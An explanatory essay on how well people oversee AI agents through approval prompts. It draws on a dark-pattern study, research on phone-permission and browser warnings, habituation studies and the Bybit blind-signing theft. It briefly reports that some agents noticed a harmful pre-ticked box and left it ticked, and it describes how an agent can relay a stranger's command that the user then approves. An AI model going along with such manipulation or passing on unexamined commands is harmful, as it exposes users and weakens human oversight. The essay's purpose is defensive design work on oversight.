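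The researchers built 16 websites modeled on popular shops, social networks and video services, each with one dark pattern. They first ran six agents on the sites without supervision. Some agents detected a manipulation but went along with it. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3, for example, detected the ticked box but left it ticked because the task didn't require changing it. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

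Twenty-two people then did eight of the tasks themselves and oversaw Operator on the other eight, without knowing that the study was about manipulation. They oversaw Operator by watching a recording of its work, which they could pause. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the rest counted as refusal.

Averaged over the 16 tasks, participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing Operator. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows a higher avoidance rate with oversight in ten, the same rate in four and a lower rate in two.

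Operator may deserve much of the credit. On the 11 manipulations it had avoided without help, participants usually only had to leave a good choice unchanged. The five on which it had stopped to ask are a better test of the participants' own judgment.

| Manipulation | Avoided working alone | Avoided overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
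| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Average of these five | 33% | 54% |
| Average of the other 11 | 90% | 98% |

When the agent needed a decision from the user, participants avoided the manipulation only about half the time, which was still better than when they worked alone. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person changes a rate by about nine points, and the differences between individual rows mean little.

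Part of this improvement came from caution. Participants often stopped the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and so avoided manipulations they hadn't identified. All 16 sites were manipulative, so the study measures something like the unsafe approval rate but not the legitimate approval rate. It can't show how often the same caution would have stopped a harmless task.

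The participants also noticed less manipulation when they oversaw the agent. They said they had seen none in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Several looked only at the item the agent had selected. One said of the other products on the page, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices, because the display showed its actions but not its reasons.

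A permission prompt narrows attention even more, since it shows one action without the page or file that led to it. However, an agent at a permission prompt waits for an answer, whereas in this study doing nothing counted as approval.

### A stranger's instruction and an agent's request

Refusing to run any command from a stranger is a simple rule that works well. People lose little by following it, because they rarely need a command from a page they don't know, and they don't have to understand the shell. The same rule would make a coding agent useless. Its user has to allow most of the commands it proposes, and so has to tell the safe ones from the harmful ones, which is much harder than rejecting them all.

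An agent's user has some advantages over a ClickFix victim, who has only the attacker's account of what the command is for. The user set the task, so they can compare the command with it. If they asked for a repair to a failing test and the agent proposes deleting a folder of photographs, they can see the mismatch without knowing why it arose. They can also ask the agent for an explanation or a safer alternative, and an honest but mistaken agent may well correct itself.

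But a familiar agent also gives the user less reason to be suspicious, because most of its earlier requests were harmless and served the user's own purpose. Approving the next one takes a single keystroke, and the user is in the middle of work they want to finish. We therefore can't infer from the ClickFix figures whether people would approve an agent's harmful command more or less often than they would run a stranger's.

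The two situations also overlap. An agent that can't get a program to work may search the web, find a suggested command and propose it. The command comes from a stranger, but the user sees it as the agent's request, within a task they set. Somebody who would never paste a command from an unknown website might approve this one, because its text doesn't show where the agent found it. A harness that records the pages an agent reads could search them for the command and show the source beside it, so that the user could apply the rule about strangers.

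## Lessons from security warnings, app permissions and transaction signing

Phones, browsers and cryptocurrency wallets asked people to approve technical requests long before coding agents did. Early Android phones showed users a screen similar to a modern permission prompt. It accurately listed what an app would be able to do and let them install the app or cancel.

### Android's permission lists

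In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, such as "Read SMS or MMS," which lets an app read text messages. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether these lists informed people. They surveyed 308 Android users online, then interviewed 25 others and watched them install apps on their own phones.

In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory, 4 of 24 people looked at them while installing a coupon app. Ten others knew about the permission list but didn't look, and the remaining ten didn't know it existed. Three of those who knew about it said they had stopped reading it.

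Each person in the survey also answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. Only 8 of 302 people got all three right. Of the individual answers, 21% were right, but 53% included at least one correct option. Many people knew roughly what a permission concerned but not exactly what it allowed.

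The page's large category headings made this worse. The permission to call phone numbers appeared under "Services that cost you money." About 35% correctly said it lets an app place calls, but 32% thought it lets an app charge purchases to a credit card. A permission prompt that puts a short description above the exact command could mislead people in the same way.

People also found it hard to tell what an app could *not* do. Only 9 of the 25 people in the laboratory knew whether an app they had chosen could send text messages without their knowledge. One who got it wrong had some experience writing Android software, but he didn't know whether sending texts required its own permission, so he couldn't conclude anything from its absence. Someone checking that a command won't send data over the network has a similar problem, because they have to know which of the programs in it can.

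Six of the 25 could correctly explain at least 70% of an app's permissions, and two of those six were among the four who had looked at the list during the installation. In terms of the steps of vetting, this gives

P(look and understand) = 4/24 × 2/4 ≈ 8%

The numbers are tiny, but only about a quarter of the participants understood permissions well, so drawing everyone's attention to the list would probably not have been enough.

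Shell commands have some advantages over these lists. The permission "Modify/delete SD card contents" covers every file on a memory card, while `rm notes.txt` names one file. Developers also know more about shells than most phone users know about Android. But a phone user saw the list only when installing an app, while a developer may see a prompt every few minutes.

The study also gives reason to doubt people's accounts of their own caution. In the survey, 56.7% said they had at some point decided against an app because of its permissions. When interviewers asked for details, only 5 of 25 could give them. Two of those five understood permissions poorly, and one couldn't describe any correctly. So a refusal alone doesn't show that the decision was informed.

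Felt and colleagues recommended that Android describe risks instead of resources. "Full Internet access," for example, could become "use your data plan." They also recommended that Android stop showing permissions that carry no clear risk. A harness could follow this second recommendation fairly easily, as Claude Code does when it runs read-only commands without asking. Describing the risks of a command is harder, because the harness would have to determine what the command will do.

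### Browser warnings in daily use

A browser shows a warning when software has found a sign of danger, and the warning usually recommends leaving the page. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured how people responded to 25.4 million such warnings in Chrome and Firefox, using data from users who shared statistics with the browser makers. The table shows how often users ignored the warning and continued to the site.

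| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site that spreads malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection that may not be secure | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The connection warning, known as an SSL warning, means the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the right website. Someone may be intercepting the connection, or the website may be badly configured.

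These figures are much better than those from laboratory studies. In two earlier experiments, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through a similar Firefox connection warning. In one of them, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers may have approved dangerous commands for the same reasons.

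Chrome users ignored the connection warning about twice as often as Firefox users, partly because of the warning's design and partly because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked every time. Akhawe and Felt describe a user who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. That user ignores one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%), although the decisions are the same. Allow-rules can change the approval rate for a coding agent's commands in the same way.

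However, differences in design accounted for a third to a half of the gap between the browsers in how often users obeyed warnings. When Google briefly showed a version of Firefox's warning in Chrome, the share of warnings that users obeyed rose to 44%.

Technical knowledge did not reliably make people more cautious. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, ignored 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux offers no special protection against phishing. But in Chrome, Linux users ignored fewer malware warnings than Windows users did. An operating system is only a rough sign of expertise, but these results don't support the assumption that developers will take prompts more seriously than other people do.

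Users were also quickest to dismiss the warning they saw most often. More than half of Chrome's connection warnings concerned a certificate (a website's proof of identity) from an unknown issuer, and users ignored 82% of these. They ignored 57% of the much rarer warnings about expired certificates, and took longer to do so. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. Expired certificates may also surprise people more, because they often appear on sites that used to work.

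Very few people looked for more information. Users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's connection warnings, and nobody clicked "Technical Details" in Firefox. Claude Code's option to press a key for an explanation may be used just as rarely, so a harness should show any fact that could change the user's decision in the prompt itself.

### Obeying a warning and understanding it

People can obey a warning without understanding it, for example by leaving a website because the page looks alarming. Someone who understands the warning knows what the threat is, what data is at risk and how likely a false alarm is, and may reasonably decide to continue.

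In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned Chrome's connection warning to try to improve both outcomes. They removed technical terms and shortened the text, which lowered its reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade. They then tested this text and four existing ones in short online surveys, with 7,537 responses in all.

One question asked what might happen if a person ignored the warning while checking email. There were two options: the computer might get malware, or a hacker might read the email. The second is correct. With the old text, 37.7% of people answered correctly, and with the new text, 49.2% did. Random guessing would have given 50%. The new text also didn't teach people which data was at risk. When asked what a hacker might see if they ignored the warning on a bank's website, most people chose every option, including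 documents on their own computer.

Felt and colleagues then tested the new text and a new visual design on users of early versions of Chrome. The new design had a bright blue button for leaving the site and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced."

| Text | Visual design | Warnings obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New | 58.3% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the design, and the new text alone had almost no effect. After Google released the new warning to everyone, the share of warnings that users obeyed rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. This is one of the longest-lasting gains in research on warnings, but most Chrome users saw at most one connection warning a month, so they had little chance to get used to it.

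Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings were caused by real attacks, so the redesign may have made people leave dangerous and harmless sites equally often, without helping them tell the two apart. That is acceptable for a browser warning, because leaving a harmless site is usually a minor inconvenience. It would be a serious problem for permission prompts, because a harness that made "no" bright blue and hid "yes" would mainly stop people from running harmless commands, such as their tests.

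Such a design makes sense only when the harness detects some other sign that a command is dangerous, such as a path outside the project. For ordinary prompts, the user has to understand the command, and the redesign improved obedience much more than understanding.

### Making people look at the important part

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested designs that make people look at one part of a screen before they can approve a request. They asked people to review online games, one of which seemed to require new software. The installation screen named the publisher as either Microsoft or an obviously misspelled imitation. Participants didn't know the study was about security, and each saw only one such screen.

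In one design, a yellow highlight moved to the publisher's name, and participants had to wait five seconds before they could install. In another, they had to type the name. A second experiment used similar designs on a request for access either to a website cookie, which is harmless, or to every file on the computer.

| Request and design | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
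|---|---|---|
| Installation, ordinary screen | 53 of 87 (61%) | 64 of 101 (63%) |
| Installation, highlight and 5-second wait | 30 of 96 (31%) | 56 of 94 (60%) |
| Installation, typing the name | 31 of 96 (32%) | 50 of 84 (60%) |
| File access, ordinary screen | 41 of 81 (51%) | 47 of 82 (57%) |
| File access, highlight and 5-second wait | 10 of 37 (27%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| File access, highlight and 10-second wait | 7 of 37 (19%) | 8 of 34 (24%) |
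| File access, typing the permission | 2 of 28 (7%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

With the ordinary installation screen, people approved the harmful request almost as often as the harmless one. The highlight and the typing halved approvals of the harmful request but barely changed approvals of the harmless one, so people were better at telling the two apart, not just more likely to refuse.

The results for file access were less encouraging, because the designs also reduced approvals of harmless requests. Doubling the wait to ten seconds seems mainly to have discouraged approval in general. The groups were small, so the experiment can't rule out a real improvement. But people have to think about whether a game needs access to every file, which is harder than recognizing a misspelled name once they look at it.

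Looking also didn't guarantee a good decision. Of the 31 people who typed the misspelled name and installed the software, 23 later picked that name correctly from a list, so they had noticed it and continued. In pilot tests, people who did this often said that their antivirus software would protect them. A developer who notices an odd path in a command may similarly approve it because they trust the agent or have a backup.

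To test whether these designs still work after many repetitions, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had 872 people answer the same pop-up over and over. One line of the pop-up contained nothing useful for the first two and a half minutes, then changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. When the instruction first appeared, 14% of people who saw an ordinary pop-up followed it, compared with 44% to 74% of those who saw designs that directed their attention to that line. Yellow text on a black background had worked fairly well on the installation screen, but only 15% of people who saw it here followed the instruction.

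The whole task took five minutes, so these results can't show whether the designs would still work after a week. Some people may also have pressed "No" because the delays annoyed them and they wanted to stop.

A harness could use this approach for commands if it could identify the part that matters. It could highlight the folder that a command will delete, or ask the user to type the folder's name. Another design, which made people move the mouse across the important text, added three to four seconds once they were used to it. At 100 prompts a day, that would add five to seven minutes. Typing out a whole command would take much longer, and users could do it without learning that `find` deletes everything when `-delete` comes before `-name`.

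### Warnings that change their appearance

People get used to warnings very quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) used brain scans to show that activity in areas that process vision fell sharply the second time people saw a security warning. It fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) found that this advantage lasted throughout a five-day experiment.

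These experiments measured attention rather than decisions. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues also followed 102 students for three weeks as they installed apps on their own phones. Each weekday, the students had to choose three apps from a store that the researchers secretly controlled, which listed each app's permissions before installation. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and had tested them on these rules.

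At first, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, and those whose warnings had changing colors, symbols and animations refused 76%. The students knew from the start which permissions to refuse, so a lack of knowledge can't easily explain the fall. Some may have stopped caring because nothing bad had happened, but that wouldn't explain why refusals fell less when the warnings varied.

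The fixed warnings always looked the same, but the permissions they listed changed from app to app, just as the command changes from one permission prompt to the next. Changing the text within a familiar design was evidently not enough to keep people's attention.

In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning reduced the odds that a student would refuse a risky app. After n warnings,

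odds of refusal ≈ starting odds × e^(−bn)

where b is about 0.027 for fixed warnings and 0.012 for changing ones. A refusal rate of 87% corresponds to odds of about 6.7. At these rates, refusals would fall to 50% after about 70 fixed warnings or 160 changing ones.

The students saw about five warnings a day, so 70 warnings took them roughly three weeks. A developer who sees 100 prompts a day would reach 70 on the first day and 160 on the second. This comparison is rough, because the students' attention partly recovered overnight and nobody knows whether 100 prompts in a day have the same effect as 100 spread over a month. But it suggests that a design that keeps changing would delay the decline without preventing it.

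Showing fewer prompts may therefore help more than redesigning them. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues returned to their pop-up experiment and varied how often the pop-up appeared. According to Vance and colleagues' summary, showing it more often cut to a third the share of people who immediately noticed a change.

### Blind signing and the Bybit theft

Cryptocurrency users face a similar problem with much more money at stake. They authorize a transaction by signing it with a secret key. People who hold large sums often keep the key on a small hardware device with its own screen, so that someone who breaks into their computer can't sign without them. The device receives the exact data of the transaction. For a simple payment, it can show the amount and the recipient, but for a more complicated transaction it may show only a long string of characters. Approving data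 without being able to interpret it is called blind signing.

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several people at Bybit had to approve any transfer from the wallet. They reviewed what looked like a routine transfer on a website that the thieves had tampered with, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. The hardware devices they used to sign received the real transaction, but in a form that did not make its effect clear.

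The signers thus had a readable but false description, and they couldn't easily read the accurate record. Showing the exact command likewise doesn't protect users of a coding agent if they can't read it and rely on the agent's description instead.

Requiring several approvals didn't prevent the theft. If three people each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a problem, at least one would notice it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). But people who look at the same false description tend to make the same mistake. Likewise, a second person who reads the same command and description may add little unless they know something the first doesn't.

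### Clear signing

Clear signing means the device translates a transaction into plain terms, such as "Send 500 dollars to this address" or "Give this address control of the wallet." The translation has to come from a source the signer can trust, or it has the same weakness as the website that Bybit's staff used.

Good translations also take work, because complicated transactions call programs on the blockchain (the shared record of all transactions), and somebody has to describe what each program does. Without a description, the device may have to show data that the owner can't read. Weng's prototype for checking shell commands had the same problem with tools missing from its list.

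A translation can still leave people confused. Android's permission lists were already in plain English, and Chrome's simpler warning text raised the share of correct answers only to the level expected from guessing. Hossain and colleagues had more success when they stated an action's consequences. This suggests that a device should show who will control the wallet after a transaction, not just translate the name of the function the transaction calls. An experiment could test this by comparing how well wallet owners judge raw and translated transactions.

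Shell commands are harder to translate than transactions. A transaction matters mostly because it changes who owns or controls what, and some wallets simulate it to show those changes before the owner signs. A command can change any file the user can change, start other programs or contact a server. The closest equivalent to clear signing for a command is a trial run that reports its effects.

The pace of the work also differs. Someone about to move hundreds of millions of dollars can spend ten minutes checking one transaction and call a colleague to confirm the details. A developer can't do that for every `npm test`, but could do it before an agent deletes a company's live database. Before running a command like that, the harness could show the database's name and number of customer records, taken from a source other than the agent, and require the user to type the name.
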